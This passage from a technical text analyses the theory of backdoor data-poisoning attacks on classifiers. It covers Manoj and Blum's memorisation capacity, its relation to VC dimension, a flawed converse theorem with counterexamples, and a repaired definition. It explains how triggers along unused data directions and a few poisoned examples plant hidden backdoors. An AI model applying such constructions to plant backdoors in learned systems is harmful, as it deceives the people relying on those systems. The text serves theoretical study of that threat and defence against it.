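Manoj and Blum finish the proof by applying their result for linear classifiers, but it doesn't strictly apply. It assumes that the trigger is exactly orthogonal to the data subspace, and a random trigger is only nearly orthogonal. We can fix this by putting the extra weight along u, the part of η outside the subspace, instead of along η. Ordinary points have no component along u, so their scores don't change. If w* has length 1, the part of η inside the subspace can shift a marked point's score by at most γ, and a large enough weight on u offsets this shift.

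The three-dimensional example illustrates the repair. The trigger (0.48, 0.36, 0.8) has length 1, and its part inside the data plane has length 0.6, which is less than the margin. Adding the trigger moves the negative point (−2, 0, 0) to (−1.52, 0.36, 0.8), whose true label is still negative. The classifier with weights (1, 0, 4) gives this point a score of −1.52 + 3.2 = 1.68, so it labels the point positive.

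The repaired argument also shows that the attacker needs fewer dimensions than either formula gives. The true labels stay the same if the component of η along w* is shorter than the margin, however long the rest of the projection is. For γ = 0.5 and 99% confidence, Dasgupta and Gupta's bound for a single direction gives 52 dimensions, whether the data subspace has 10 dimensions or 50.

An attacker who knows the margin γ needs fewer dimensions, as long as d > s. A random trigger shorter than γ preserves the labels of all ordinary points whatever its direction, and part of it almost surely lies outside the subspace. If that part is short, the learner needs a large weight to fit the poisoned examples, but ERM does not penalise large weights. The stronger condition on d therefore matters mainly for triggers that are long compared with the margin.

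The attacker still needs ordinary examples from the class they want mislabelled, and must be able to add an arbitrary vector to them. This may be possible, at least approximately, with image pixels. It is harder with a spam filter that counts words, because a random direction would require fractional changes to nearly all the counts.

### Two classifiers in one

All of these constructions rely on the learner fitting two classifiers at once, one that gives ordinary inputs their true labels and one that gives marked inputs the attacker's label, t. Manoj and Blum gave the simplest example in the talk presenting their work. Inputs have three bits, and the third bit is 0 in all ordinary data. The learner uses decision lists, which are sequences of rules of the form "if this bit has this value, answer with this label". If the true decision list ignores the third bit, the attacker can set that bit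 to 1 as a trigger. The learner can then fit all the data by adding the rule "if x₃ = 1, answer t" to the front of the true list.

In a linear classifier, the two parts can be completely separate even though they share one weight vector. Peinemann and colleagues prove this for a linear model trained with a penalty on large weights, when the attacker adds a single artificial point along an unused direction, such as (0, 0, r), to the training data. The best weight vector is then the sum of two orthogonal parts. One is what the learner would have found without the attack, and the other lies along the unused direction and depends only on the poisoned point. Ordinary inputs have no component in that direction, so the poisoned and clean models give them the same score.

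They tested this by adding a column of zeros to real data sets and using it as the unused direction. The two models' predictions agreed to two decimal places on each of 100 test inputs.

The backdoor is less cleanly separated from the ordinary task when the attacker has to use marked ordinary inputs, as in Manoj and Blum's framework. A learner that penalises large weights tends to fit the point (−1.5, 0.7, 1) with the label +1 by reducing the first weight as well as raising the third. This makes little difference to ERM, which minimises only the number of errors, because some classifier makes none.

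If the data leave more directions unused, the learner can fit more than two classifiers at once. We can give the example a fourth coordinate, also zero in ordinary data, and use the weights (1, 0, 4, −4). Adding the trigger (0, 0, 1, 0) makes the classifier label every negative point positive, and adding the trigger (0, 0, 0, 1) makes it label every positive point negative. A point with both triggers gets its correct label because the two extra terms cancel.

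## Memorisation capacity: the definition and what it measures

An attacker can backdoor a linear learner when the learner can label marked inputs either way and still fit the ordinary data. Manoj and Blum measure this freedom for any hypothesis class with the *memorisation capacity*, which is the number of separate sets of inputs that a classifier can label arbitrarily while still labelling all ordinary data correctly.

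### The definition

Fix a hypothesis class H, a data distribution D, a true labeller h* and a family C of candidate sets, each of which is a set of possible inputs. Then H can memorise k sets from C on top of h* if C contains k non-empty sets X₁, …, X_k, no two of which overlap, with the following property. For every choice of labels b₁, …, b_k, each +1 or −1, some classifier ĥ in H meets two conditions:

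1. ĥ(x) = bᵢ for every x in Xᵢ, for all i from 1 to k.
2. P[ĥ(x) = h*(x)] = 1, with x drawn from D.

The memorisation capacity, written mcap(h*, H, C), is the largest such k. Manoj and Blum write mcap(h*, H) when C contains every non-empty set to which D assigns a probability, and mcap(H) for the largest value of mcap(h*, H) over all true labellers h* in H.

In the three-dimensional example of the last section, X₁ can be the set of marked negative points. The weights (1, 0, 4) and (1, 0, 0) both classify ordinary data correctly but give the points in X₁ opposite labels, so the capacity is at least 1.

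An even simpler filter illustrates each part of the definition. It computes a single score x for each message and calls the message spam when x > c, so the learner only chooses the threshold c. Ordinary spam has scores spread evenly between 1 and 3, other mail has scores spread evenly between −3 and −1, and the true threshold is 0. Any threshold from −1 up to 1 classifies all ordinary mail correctly. The one-point set {0} can then have either label, since c = −0.5 makes it spam and c = 0.5 makes it not spam.

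Each of the sets {−0.5} and {0.5} can also take either label. But no threshold makes −0.5 spam and 0.5 not spam, so the filter cannot memorise both sets together, and its capacity is 1. The definition requires all 2ᵏ combinations because an attacker with several triggers may want a different label for each.

The capacity also depends on the true labeller. If the true threshold were 2, some ordinary mail would score just above it and some just below, so every other threshold would misclassify some of this mail. The capacity would then be 0, even with the same classifiers and the same distribution of scores.

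Condition 2 requires agreement with probability one. If 99.9% were enough, a set of rare messages that do occur could count towards H's memorisation capacity, but an attack that uses those messages fails once the learner has enough clean data.

The requirement that the sets don't overlap is redundant, because an input in two sets would need two labels at once in some of the combinations. The sets must be non-empty, though, because an empty set meets condition 1 trivially and could otherwise be counted any number of times.

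### Why every counted set has probability zero

Manoj and Blum call the sets irrelevant, meaning that they have probability zero under D. They don't list this as a condition, but it follows from the other two. For any counted set Xᵢ, some classifier in H labels all of Xᵢ +1, another labels all of Xᵢ −1, and both agree with h* with probability one. The two therefore agree with each other with probability one. Since they disagree on every point of Xᵢ, Xᵢ must have probability zero.

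A set counts only if it is irrelevant and H contains classifiers that label it either way while still classifying ordinary data correctly. Scores above 3, for example, are irrelevant because they never occur in ordinary mail, but they don't count because every threshold that classifies ordinary mail correctly labels them spam.

### Which sets an attacker can use

An attacker can place poisoned examples only where an allowed patch function takes ordinary inputs. When Manoj and Blum discuss attacks, they therefore restrict the family C. For a target label t, it contains one set for each allowed patch:

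C = { patch(S) : patch is allowed },

where S is the support of D among inputs whose true label is not t, or roughly the region where those inputs fall. Each set in C consists of all the marked versions of the class that the attacker wants mislabelled.

The restriction can change the capacity. Suppose a spammer wants to get spam through the one-score filter and can only shift every score by the same amount. The spammer can lower scores by at most 1 without changing the true label, so the marked spam's scores still reach at least 2. A threshold that passes all the marked spam would also pass ordinary spam with scores between 1 and 2, so no set in C counts and the capacity is 0.

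If the spammer can instead rewrite every spam message so that its score is exactly 0.5, the marked messages form the one-point set {0.5}. Their true label is still spam, a threshold of 0.7 passes them all, and a threshold of 0 blocks them all, so the capacity is now 1. By contrast, adding a fixed amount to each score leaves the spam spread over an interval of length 2, which doesn't fit into the gap in the ordinary data.

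The patched sets are a subfamily of all sets, so the capacity for patched sets is never larger than the capacity for all sets. If mcap(h*, H) is zero, the capacity for patched sets is therefore also zero whatever patches the attacker may use, but if mcap(h*, H) is positive, it depends on the patches.

### Comparison with the VC dimension

Manoj and Blum's Lemma 8 states that 0 ≤ mcap(H) ≤ VC(H). The lower bound holds because the capacity is a count. For the upper bound, suppose H can memorise k sets on top of some h*, and pick one input xᵢ from each set. These are k different inputs, because the sets don't overlap. For each of the 2ᵏ ways to label these inputs, H contains a classifier that labels them that way, so the VC dimension of H is at least k.

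This proof uses only condition 1. If we keep condition 2 as well, we get an exact value. Let H₀ be the set of classifiers in H that agree with h* with probability one. Then

mcap(h*, H) = VC(H₀).

The capacity is at most VC(H₀), since every classifier used in the proof above belongs to H₀. Conversely, if H₀ can label some k inputs in every possible way, then the k sets that each contain just one of these inputs satisfy the definition. The memorisation capacity thus measures how much of the learner's initial freedom, as measured by the VC dimension, remains after it has seen unlimited ordinary data.

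How much remains depends heavily on which inputs occur:

| Inputs that occur | Hypothesis class | VC dimension | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,024 strings of ten bits | Only the constant function +1 | 0 | 0 |
| All 1,024 strings of ten bits | Every function | 1,024 | 0 |
| The 512 strings that end in 0 | Every function | 1,024 | 512 |
| Only the origin | Halfspaces through the origin in d dimensions | d | d |
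| Only e₁ and −e₁ | Halfspaces through the origin in d dimensions | d | d − 1 |

Manoj and Blum use the constant function to show that the capacity can be 0. The example is not very informative, because the VC dimension is also 0. A class H of all functions on the same strings is as flexible as possible, but its capacity is still 0 because every string occurs in ordinary data. Halfspaces can also have a high VC dimension and zero capacity.

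To show that the capacity can equal the VC dimension, Manoj and Blum put all the probability on the origin and label it +1. The irrelevant sets are {e₁}, …, {e_d}, where eᵢ is the vector with a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere. For any labels b₁, …, b_d, the halfspace with weights (b₁, …, b_d) gives eᵢ the score bᵢ, so it labels eᵢ correctly. It gives the origin a score of 0, which counts as +1, so it also labels ordinary data correctly.

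This example breaks the framework's assumption that each label has a probability of at least 1/50, because only one label occurs, as in the constant-function example. Under that assumption, halfspaces through the origin have a capacity of at most d − 1. Suppose they could memorise d sets, and pick one vector from each. The d vectors must be linearly independent, because halfspaces through the origin cannot label dependent vectors in every way. Since the label −1 has positive probability, some ordinary input v has a negative score under all of the 2ᵈ classifiers. Write v as a weighted sum of the d vectors, and choose the label +1 for those with positive weights and −1 for those with negative weights. The classifier that produces these labels gives v a score of at least 0, which contradicts v having a negative score under every classifier.

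The last row of the table shows that a capacity of d − 1 is possible with balanced classes. Half of the ordinary inputs are e₁, labelled +1, and half are −e₁, labelled −1. Classifying these correctly only requires a positive first weight, so the learner can use the other d − 1 weights to give e₂, …, e_d any labels. For the thresholds of the one-score filter, balanced classes don't lower the maximum, because the capacity and the VC dimension are both 1.

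### Other meanings of memorisation

Researchers also say that a network memorises its training data when it fits random labels. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) gave every CIFAR-10 training image a random label, and an image-recognition network still fitted all of them. Its accuracy on new images was 9.78%, about what guessing among the ten classes would give. When they randomised only some of the labels, the networks again fitted the whole training set, but test error rose steadily with the share of random labels. The wrong labels were on ordinary images, so memorising them interfered with the real task. Memorisation capacity counts only what a classifier can memorise without such interference. A class can fit random labels and still have no memorisation capacity, as can happen with the class of all functions on ten-bit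 strings, which can fit any labels.

Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017), in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, likewise take memorisation to be what networks do when trained on noise. One of their experiments comes closer to Manoj and Blum's idea. When they mixed noise examples into MNIST, a network needed more hidden units to reach its best accuracy on held-out data. They suggest that the extra units let the network fit the noise without disturbing what it learns from real examples. On CIFAR-10 they saw the same trend when the noise was random images, but not when it was random labels on real images. This fits the theory, because random images, unlike real ones, practically never occur in ordinary data.

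Arpit and colleagues also define an *effective capacity*, the set of classifiers that a given training procedure can reach. Manoj and Blum's memorisation capacity is instead defined over all of H, including classifiers that the usual training methods might never find.

Memorisation can also refer to a single training example. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, measure how much a training algorithm memorises the label of example i by

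mem(i) = P[h(xᵢ) = yᵢ after training on all the data] − P[h(xᵢ) = yᵢ after training without example i].

They estimated a closely related quantity for ImageNet by training 2,000 models on random subsets of the data. About 32% of the training images had a score of at least 0.3. Removing these images lowered accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for a random set of the same size. The highly memorised images were a mixture of unusual examples, outliers and mislabelled images. Feldman had argued in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019) that a learner may need to memorise rare examples to get close to the best possible accuracy, because rare cases make up a large part of real data. But the labels on an irrelevant set have no effect on accuracy, because its inputs never occur.

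A backdoor can work even when the learner hardly memorises the attacker's examples by Feldman and Zhang's measure. Suppose a hundred marked spam messages in the training set have the label "not spam". If we leave one of them out, the filter will probably still label it "not spam", because it can learn to associate the mark with that label from the other ninety-nine. The score for each message is then close to zero.

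The phrase "memorisation capacity" more often refers to the number of examples that a network of a given size can fit. According to *Memorization Capacity of Invariant Convolutional Neural Nets* (2026), research on this question goes back to the 1960s. In *Small ReLU networks are powerful memorizers*, Yun, Sra and Jadbabaie (2018) define a network's capacity as the largest N such that the network can fit any N distinct inputs with any labels. They prove, for instance, that a network with two hidden layers of 2,000 units each can fit any million points when each label is a single number. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) uses "capacity" for the largest set of facts that a transformer, the type of network behind language models, reproduces without error after training.

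Yun and colleagues point out that their number requires the network to fit every set of N points, while the VC dimension requires only one such set. Their number is therefore never larger than the VC dimension. For lines in the plane with two labels, the VC dimension is 3 but their number is 2, because no line can separate the middle of three points in a row from the other two.

For deep networks the difference can almost vanish. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2021), in *On the Optimal Memorization Power of ReLU Neural Networks*, prove that about √N parameters are enough to fit any N points that aren't too close together. Up to logarithmic factors, a network needs that many even to fit every possible labelling of a single set of N points. Yang and Yang (2026), in *Memorization capacity of deep ReLU neural networks characterized by width and depth*, note that the number of parameters has to grow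 in proportion to N if the points can be arbitrarily close.

These results don't involve a data distribution or a true labeller, but they still give a lower bound on Manoj and Blum's capacity when ordinary data consist of only n distinct inputs. A network that can fit any N points, with N larger than n, can label those n inputs correctly and give any N − n other inputs arbitrary labels, so its capacity in Manoj and Blum's sense is at least N − n. With 900,000 distinct ordinary inputs, the network with two layers of 2,000 units would have a capacity of at least 100,000. If ordinary data fill a continuous region, this argument gives no bound, however large N is. Capacity can also be large when N is small. Halfspaces in 100 dimensions have N = 2, because they cannot fit every labelling of three points on a line, but if e₁ and −e₁ are the only inputs that occur, their capacity is at least 99.

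## Does capacity decide whether an attack exists? The two theorems and a gap

Manoj and Blum state two theorems meant to make memorisation capacity an exact test of vulnerability. The first, that a backdoor attack exists if the capacity for patched sets is at least 1, is true. The second, that no attack exists if this capacity is 0, is false as stated, and its proof has a gap. A small change to the definition of capacity makes the second theorem true.

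### Why a capacity of 1 is enough

As before, S is the support of D among inputs whose true label is not the target label t, and the family C contains the set patch(S) for every allowed patch. Theorem 9 states that if mcap(h*, H, C) ≥ 1, the attacker can meet all three conditions for success, however much clean data the learner collects. The proof has four steps:

1. Since the capacity is at least 1, there is an allowed patch and a classifier ĥ in H that gives the label t to every point of patch(S) and agrees with h* on ordinary data with probability one.
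2. The attacker draws m ordinary inputs whose true label is not t, applies the patch and labels the results t. The patch preserves true labels, so all these labels are wrong.
3. ĥ fits the clean and the poisoned examples together, so ERM returns some classifier without training errors.
4. The poisoned examples are an independent sample of marked inputs. If m is at least of order (VC(H) + log(1/δ))/ε_adv, then with probability at least 1 − δ every classifier in H that fits them gives the label t to at least a share 1 − ε_adv of all marked inputs.

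Every classifier that ERM could return fits the poisoned examples and therefore has the backdoor, so more clean data can't remove it.

If the spammer in the one-score filter rewrites every spam message to score 0.5, a single poisoned example forces the threshold c to be at least 0.5, and all the rewritten spam gets through.

### Several backdoors at once

Theorem 25, in the appendix, extends the result to k backdoors with target labels t₁, …, t_k. The attacker adds a separate poisoned sample for each backdoor. If the capacity is at least k, some classifier in H labels the i-th marked set tᵢ for every i and still agrees with h* on ordinary data. The rest of the proof is the same, except that it splits the failure probability δ across the k + 1 samples, so log(1/δ) becomes log(k/δ).

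The earlier linear example with four coordinates and two triggers is a case of this. The weights (1, 0, ±4, ±4) give the two marked sets all four combinations of labels, so the capacity is at least 2.

The theorem needs a small correction to require that the i-th set consist of marked inputs whose true label is not tᵢ. Manoj and Blum fix the target labels first, but then take the k sets from a family that mixes marked positives with marked negatives. Suppose the one-score filter has only two patches, one that changes nothing and one that changes the score of spam to 0.5 and leaves other mail alone. The set {0.5} gives a capacity of 1. But if the attacker's target label is "spam", perhaps to get a competitor's newsletters blocked, no attack exists because the attacker cannot mark legitimate mail.

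Theorem 25 shows that the number of backdoor attacks possible at once is at least the capacity. There can be more, because capacity counts only backdoors that can be present or absent independently of each other. For example, if the spammer can rewrite spam to a score of either 0.25 or 0.5, the threshold c = 0.7 lets both kinds through. The filter then has two backdoors, but its capacity is still 1, because any threshold that passes 0.5 also passes 0.25. Manoj and Blum's summary in their 2021 talk, that capacity "dictates the number of backdoor attacks simultaneously possible", is therefore stronger than what the theorem shows.

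### The proof that zero capacity prevents attacks

Theorem 10 is the converse. If the capacity for patched sets is 0, the attacker cannot succeed. The capacity has to be 0 for both labels because the attacker chooses the target label.

Manoj and Blum argue by contradiction. They suppose the capacity is 0 but some patch and target label t give a successful attack for every choice of ε_adv and δ. With enough clean data, the trained classifier ĥ also has error below any chosen ε_clean on ordinary inputs. Let X = patch(S) be the set of marked inputs.

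The first part of the proof is meant to show that X has probability zero under D. Suppose instead that its probability is p > 0, and choose ε_adv and ε_clean both below p/(1 + p). If ĥ gives the label t to a share 1 − ε_adv of X, it mislabels ordinary inputs with a total probability of at least

(1 − ε_adv)·p > p/(1 + p) > ε_clean,

which contradicts its low error on ordinary inputs.

The second part shows that X can have either label, because the true labeller gives it the label other than t and ĥ gives it t. So X counts towards the capacity, which must be at least 1 after all.

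Each part has a flaw. In the first, the success condition is about the share of *marked* inputs that get the label t, but the calculation uses shares of X under the *ordinary* distribution, which can be very different. Suppose the spammer's rewriting changes only the scores up to 2.98, which cover 99% of spam. The threshold c = 0.7 then passes 99% of the messages the spammer sends. But all the ordinary mail in X scores above 2.98, and the filter passes none of it.

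This example also shows why the attack has to succeed for every ε_adv. The capacity is 0 because no threshold passes scores above 2.98 and still classifies ordinary mail correctly. Yet with ε_adv = 0.01, a single poisoned example succeeds with probability 99%. The attacker can't achieve a much smaller ε_adv, so the theorem, as Manoj and Blum interpret it in their proof, is consistent with the example.

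The flaw in the second part is more serious. A successful attack guarantees that ĥ, which is trained on one particular sample, has a small error on ordinary inputs and gives the label t to *most* marked inputs. The definition of capacity requires one fixed classifier that has no error on ordinary inputs and gives the label t to *all* marked inputs. As the clean sample grows, ERM can return a different classifier each time, with ever smaller errors, even if no classifier in H has zero error on both ordinary and marked inputs.

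### An attack on a problem with zero capacity

The following counterexample is this reference's own. Half of the ordinary inputs are spread evenly over the interval [0, 1] and have the true label +1. The other half are all at the point 2 and have the true label −1. The learner chooses a number a with 0 ≤ a < 1, which gives the classifier

h_a(x) = −1 if x < a or x = 2, and +1 otherwise.

The true labeller is h₀, so the problem is realisable, and the classes are balanced. Besides the identity, the attacker has one patch, which sends every point in [0, 1] to 0 and leaves 2 unchanged. Since h₀ labels 0 as +1, the patch preserves all true labels. The target label is −1.

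The only set of marked positives is {0}. A classifier h_a labels 0 as −1 only if a is positive, and then it mislabels the ordinary inputs between 0 and a, which have probability a/2. So no classifier in the class both labels 0 as −1 and agrees with h* with probability one. The patch that changes nothing doesn't help, since the classifier would have to mislabel all of [0, 1]. If the target label is +1 instead, the attacker can't succeed, because neither patch moves the point 2 and every h_a labels it −1. The capacity is therefore 0, and by Theorem 10 there should be no attack.

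But the attacker can succeed with a single poisoned example, the point 0 labelled −1. Suppose the clean sample contains 0.03, 0.41 and 0.88, all labelled +1, and two copies of the point 2, labelled −1. Any a above 0 and up to 0.03 fits all six examples. Adding a clean example at 0.01 rules out a = 0.02 but not a = 0.005. In general, a can be any positive number up to the smallest clean example in [0, 1], which is above 0 with probability one. A perfect fit is therefore possible, so ERM has to choose a positive a, and the trained classifier labels every marked input −1. The attack succeeds with probability one for every size of the clean sample.

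The attack also stays hidden. With n clean examples, the classifier's average error on ordinary inputs is at most 1/(n + 1), or 0.1% for 999 examples. The error never reaches zero, but this bound shrinks as n grows, so the learner can't find a fixed level of error by collecting more data.

The poisoned example rules out only one classifier, the true labeller h₀. A learner with clean data might already have chosen a positive a by chance, and the poison makes this certain. The capacity does not reflect the attack because it measures the freedom the learner would have after seeing unlimited clean data. That data would leave only h₀, but any finite sample also leaves a range of positive values of a.

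### The same problem with ordinary halfspaces

Manoj and Blum's own attack on linear classifiers leads to a similar conflict, so the problem is not limited to artificial classes like the one in the interval example. In the earlier three-dimensional problem, ordinary data lie in the plane x₃ = 0, the true label is the sign of x₁, and the trigger is (0, 0, 1). That problem limited |x₁| to at most 2. Suppose instead that x₁ is unbounded, and that the first coordinate of a negative point is −1 minus an exponential random variable with mean 1. Suppose also that x₂ is independent of x₁ and uniform between 0 and 1.

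The weights (1, 0, w) give a marked negative the score x₁ + w. With w = 10, the backdoor fails only when x₁ is below −10, which happens for about 0.012% of negative points. A larger w makes this share smaller, but it never reaches zero. Any halfspace that classifies ordinary data correctly has a positive first weight, so it still gives a negative score to marked negatives whose x₁ is far enough below zero. A longer trigger doesn't change this.

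The capacity for patched sets is therefore 0 if the attacker can use only triggers along the third axis and wants negative points labelled positive. Yet the attack succeeds for every ε_adv, because the theorem on linear classifiers does not require the data to be bounded. The conflict disappears if ordinary data are bounded, as Manoj and Blum assume when they calculate the capacity of linear classifiers.

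The two counterexamples break the proof in different ways. In the interval problem, every classifier with the backdoor makes some errors on ordinary inputs. In the linear problem, a classifier can label ordinary inputs correctly, but the backdoor fails on some marked inputs for every classifier. A repaired definition has to allow both kinds of error.

In his thesis, Manoj repeats the theorem and its proof almost word for word, including the step from a trained classifier to a fixed one. Peinemann and colleagues also describe excess memorisation capacity as necessary for a backdoor in summarising the result. *A Theoretical Analysis of Backdoor Poisoning Attacks in Convolutional Neural Networks* cites the other direction, that non-zero capacity implies a successful attack, and this direction doesn't depend on the faulty proof.

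### A definition that works in both directions

To repair the definition, replace exact agreement with agreement up to any positive error. For a given patch and target label t, let Q be the distribution of marked inputs, that is, of patch(x) when x is an ordinary input whose true label is not t. The new requirement is that for every ε > 0, some classifier h in H satisfies both

- P[h(x) ≠ h*(x)] ≤ ε, with x drawn from D, and
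- P[h(x) = t] ≥ 1 − ε, with x drawn from Q.

The classifier may differ for each ε. In the interval problem, h_a with a = ε meets both conditions whenever ε is below 1. In the linear problem, the weights (1, 0, w) meet them when w is large enough.

If H has finite VC dimension, a patch and target label that meet this requirement give a successful attack for every ε_adv and δ. Suppose the training set will contain n clean and m poisoned examples. A classifier that meets both conditions for a given ε makes an error on this set with probability at most (n + m)ε. The probability that no classifier in H fits the whole set is therefore at most (n + m)ε. Since this holds for every positive ε, a perfect fit exists with probability one, and the last step of the proof of Theorem 9 applies unchanged.

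For the converse, suppose that a patch and target label t give a successful attack for every ε_adv and δ. Choose any ε > 0, set ε_adv = ε and δ = 1/4, and let the attacker choose m accordingly. Then take a clean sample large enough that, with probability at least 3/4, every classifier that fits it has an error of at most ε on ordinary inputs. With probability at least 1/2, the classifier that ERM returns has this low error and assigns label t to at least a fraction 1 − ε of marked inputs, so H must contain such a classifier. The argument does not require one classifier to work for every ε, so it avoids the gap.

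It also avoids the faulty calculation with X, because the requirement itself now implies that marked inputs are irrelevant. To see this, take classifiers h₁, h₂, h₃, … that meet the requirement for ε = 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, and so on, and consider the set of inputs on which infinitely many of them disagree with h*. A marked input falls in this set with probability one, but an ordinary input does so with probability zero, because the probabilities of disagreement on ordinary inputs have a finite sum.

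To count several backdoors, we consider k patches, each producing a group of marked inputs, with distributions Q₁, …, Q_k. The *repaired capacity* is the largest k for which H can give these groups every combination of labels with error at most ε in each group and on ordinary data, for every ε > 0. An attack exists exactly when the repaired capacity is at least 1.

The repaired capacity still can't exceed the VC dimension. If we draw one input from each Qᵢ, then for any one combination of labels, some classifier in H gives these k inputs those labels with probability at least 1 − kε. There are 2ᵏ combinations, so H can produce all of them on the same k inputs with probability at least 1 − 2ᵏkε. This probability is positive when ε is small enough, so H can label some k inputs in every way.

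### Two meanings of "realisable"

The repair matches a common definition in learning theory. *Universal Rates of Empirical Risk Minimization* (Hanneke and Xu, 2024) calls a distribution of labelled examples realisable if classifiers in H can have error arbitrarily close to zero, even if none reaches it. *A Theory of Universal Learning* (2020) uses the same convention. One of Hanneke and Xu's examples resembles the interval problem. Each classifier has a threshold t and labels a natural number 1 if it is at least t and 0 otherwise, while the true label is always 0. No classifier in the class labels every number 0, but the error approaches zero as t grows.

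An attack exists exactly when an equal mixture of ordinary inputs with their true labels and marked inputs with the label t is realisable in Hanneke and Xu's sense. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (2026) defines realisability more strictly, requiring some classifier in the class to have an error of exactly zero. The mixture in the interval problem is not realisable by that definition, although ERM can fit every sample from it.

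We could also keep exact agreement and assume that H contains the limits of its own classifiers. The sequence h₁, h₂, h₃, … from the last proof converges to the true label for almost every ordinary input and to t for almost every marked one. If H contains a classifier with these limiting labels, that classifier has zero error on both kinds of input, and it counts towards the original capacity as long as the definition ignores exceptions of probability zero among the marked inputs. Both directions of the result then hold again.

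In the interval problem, the missing limit is the classifier that labels only the points 0 and 2 negative. Adding it to the class raises the capacity to 1. In the linear problem, the limit labels a point by the sign of x₃ if x₃ is not zero, and by the sign of x₁ otherwise. No halfspace does this, so the assumption would exclude halfspaces, one of the most common classes in the theory. The version with ε is more useful because it applies to them as they are.

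A finite class always contains its limits, but its original capacity can still be misleading. Suppose a in the interval problem has to be a multiple of one billionth. The class is then finite, its capacity is 0, and the attack eventually fails. But it fails only when a clean example falls below one billionth, which would take about two billion clean examples on average.

Under the repaired definition, some problems that seemed safe are vulnerable. Suppose ordinary data are spread evenly over a disc centred on the origin, the learner uses halfspaces through the origin, and a point is positive when x₁ ≥ 0. Every halfspace other than the true one mislabels part of the disc, so the original capacity is 0. Let a patch send all positive points to (0, 1), which lies on the boundary and counts as positive. The weights (1, −0.001) give this point a negative score and mislabel only two very thin wedges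 of the disc. The repaired capacity is therefore at least 1, and an attacker can make the learned classifier label all marked positives negative. This attack needs marked inputs that lie exactly on the true boundary. Manoj and Blum's main example of a safe problem, where ordinary data fill a convex region, excludes such inputs, and its repaired capacity is still 0.

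## Natural problems that can be backdoored and natural problems that cannot

Manoj and Blum use memorisation capacity to analyse three natural learning problems. Linear classifiers can be backdoored when ordinary data leave some directions unused, but not when the data fill a solid region that the true boundary cuts through. A class of functions on an interval can be backdoored even though ordinary data can fall anywhere in the interval.

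### Linear classifiers whose data leave directions unused

Suppose ordinary data lie in an s-dimensional subspace of a d-dimensional space, within distance R of the origin. The learner uses halfspaces through the origin, the true weights w* lie in the subspace, and the attacker can add any fixed vector that preserves the true labels. The capacity for patched sets is then at least d − s (Manoj and Blum, Example 11).

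The proof gives explicit weights. Scale w* so that the ordinary points nearest the boundary have a score of 1 or −1. If the margin is γ, then w* has length 1/γ, and no ordinary score is larger than R/γ in absolute value. Let k = d − s, and choose perpendicular unit vectors v₁, …, v_k that are orthogonal to the subspace. The i-th trigger is ηᵢvᵢ, where ηᵢ is its length. For any labels b₁, …, b_k, each +1 or −1, the learner can use the weights

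w = w* + (2R/γ) · (b₁v₁/η₁ + … + b_k v_k/η_k).

Ordinary points have no component along any vᵢ, so their scores don't change. A point with the j-th trigger has a score between −R/γ and R/γ under w*. The extra weights add bⱼ · 2R/γ, so the total has the sign bⱼ, and the learner can give the k marked sets any combination of labels. The weights (1, 0, ±4, ±4) in the earlier four-dimensional example have the same form, with the largest ordinary score, 2, in place of R/γ.

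In their talk, Manoj and Blum allowed only triggers no longer than the margin and got the same bound.

The capacity is exactly d − s if, for example, ordinary data fill a ball around the origin inside the subspace. The data then determine the part of the weight vector inside the subspace, up to a common factor. Only the other d − s weights remain free, and the classifiers that differ only in these weights have VC dimension d − s.

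The capacity can also be larger than d − s. Suppose the ordinary inputs are the corners (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1) of a square, and the true label is the sign of x₁. These inputs span the plane, so d − s = 0. The trigger (0, 3) moves the two negative corners to (−1, 4) and (−1, 2) without changing their true label. A linear classifier with weights (1, 0.6) gives these marked points scores of 1.4 and 0.2, so it labels both positive, and it still classifies all four corners correctly. The capacity is therefore at least 1. The attack works because no ordinary inputs lie near the true boundary, so the learner can tilt its own boundary without misclassifying any of them.

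### Linear classifiers whose data fill a solid region

A safe problem therefore needs data that fix the boundary completely. Manoj and Blum give one in their Example 12. The learner again uses halfspaces through the origin, under three assumptions:

- All inputs lie in a closed, bounded convex set K with full dimension, such as a disc in the plane or a ball in space.
- Every ball inside K has positive probability, and sets with zero volume have probability zero.
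- No input lies exactly on the true boundary, where ⟨w*, x⟩ = 0. K itself contains such points, but they are not possible inputs.

The capacity is then 0. This is the capacity for all sets, so the result holds whatever patches the attacker may use.

The proof is by contradiction. Let K₊ and K₋ be the parts of K strictly on the positive and negative sides of the true boundary. If the capacity were at least 1, some halfspace ĥ would agree with h* on ordinary data with probability one and still mislabel some possible input y. Suppose y is in K₊, so ĥ labels it −1. The argument for K₋ is the same with the labels swapped.

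1. *The convex hull.* The convex hull of a set is the smallest convex set that contains it. Let A be any subset of K₊ that contains an ordinary positive input with probability one. Then the convex hull of A contains every interior point of K₊, meaning every point with a small ball around it inside K₊. If it missed an interior point p, there would be a hyperplane through p with the whole hull on one side. The half of the small ball on the other side contains a smaller ball, which has positive probability but no points of A. This is impossible.
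2. *Interior points.* Since ĥ is right with probability one, it labels such a set A positive. The positive side of a halfspace is convex, so it also contains the convex hull of A. Therefore ĥ labels every interior point of K₊ positive, and by the same argument it labels every interior point of K₋ negative. The mislabelled point y must then lie on the outer edge of K.
3. *The line segment.* Choose an interior point z of K₋ and draw the segment from y to z. Every point strictly between them is an interior point of K. To see this, take a ball of radius r around z that lies inside K. At a fraction λ of the way from y to z, the segments from y to this ball fill a ball of radius λr, and K contains all these segments because it is convex.
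4. *The contradiction.* The halfspace ĥ labels both y and z negative, so it labels the whole segment negative. But y is strictly on the positive side of the true boundary, so the first part of the segment is too. Its points are interior points of K₊, which ĥ labels positive.

The proof assumes that both labels occur, because otherwise z might not exist. Suppose all ordinary data fill a disc on the negative side of the true boundary. A line through the origin can touch the disc at a single point. Since a score of 0 counts as positive, a halfspace bounded by this line can label that point positive and the rest of the disc negative, so the capacity is at least 1.

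The proof does not require the boundary to pass through the origin, so it also works for the two-number spam filter, where ordinary mail can fall anywhere in a square and the true boundary is the line x₁ + x₂ = 1. That filter has capacity 0 if no message can lie exactly on the line.

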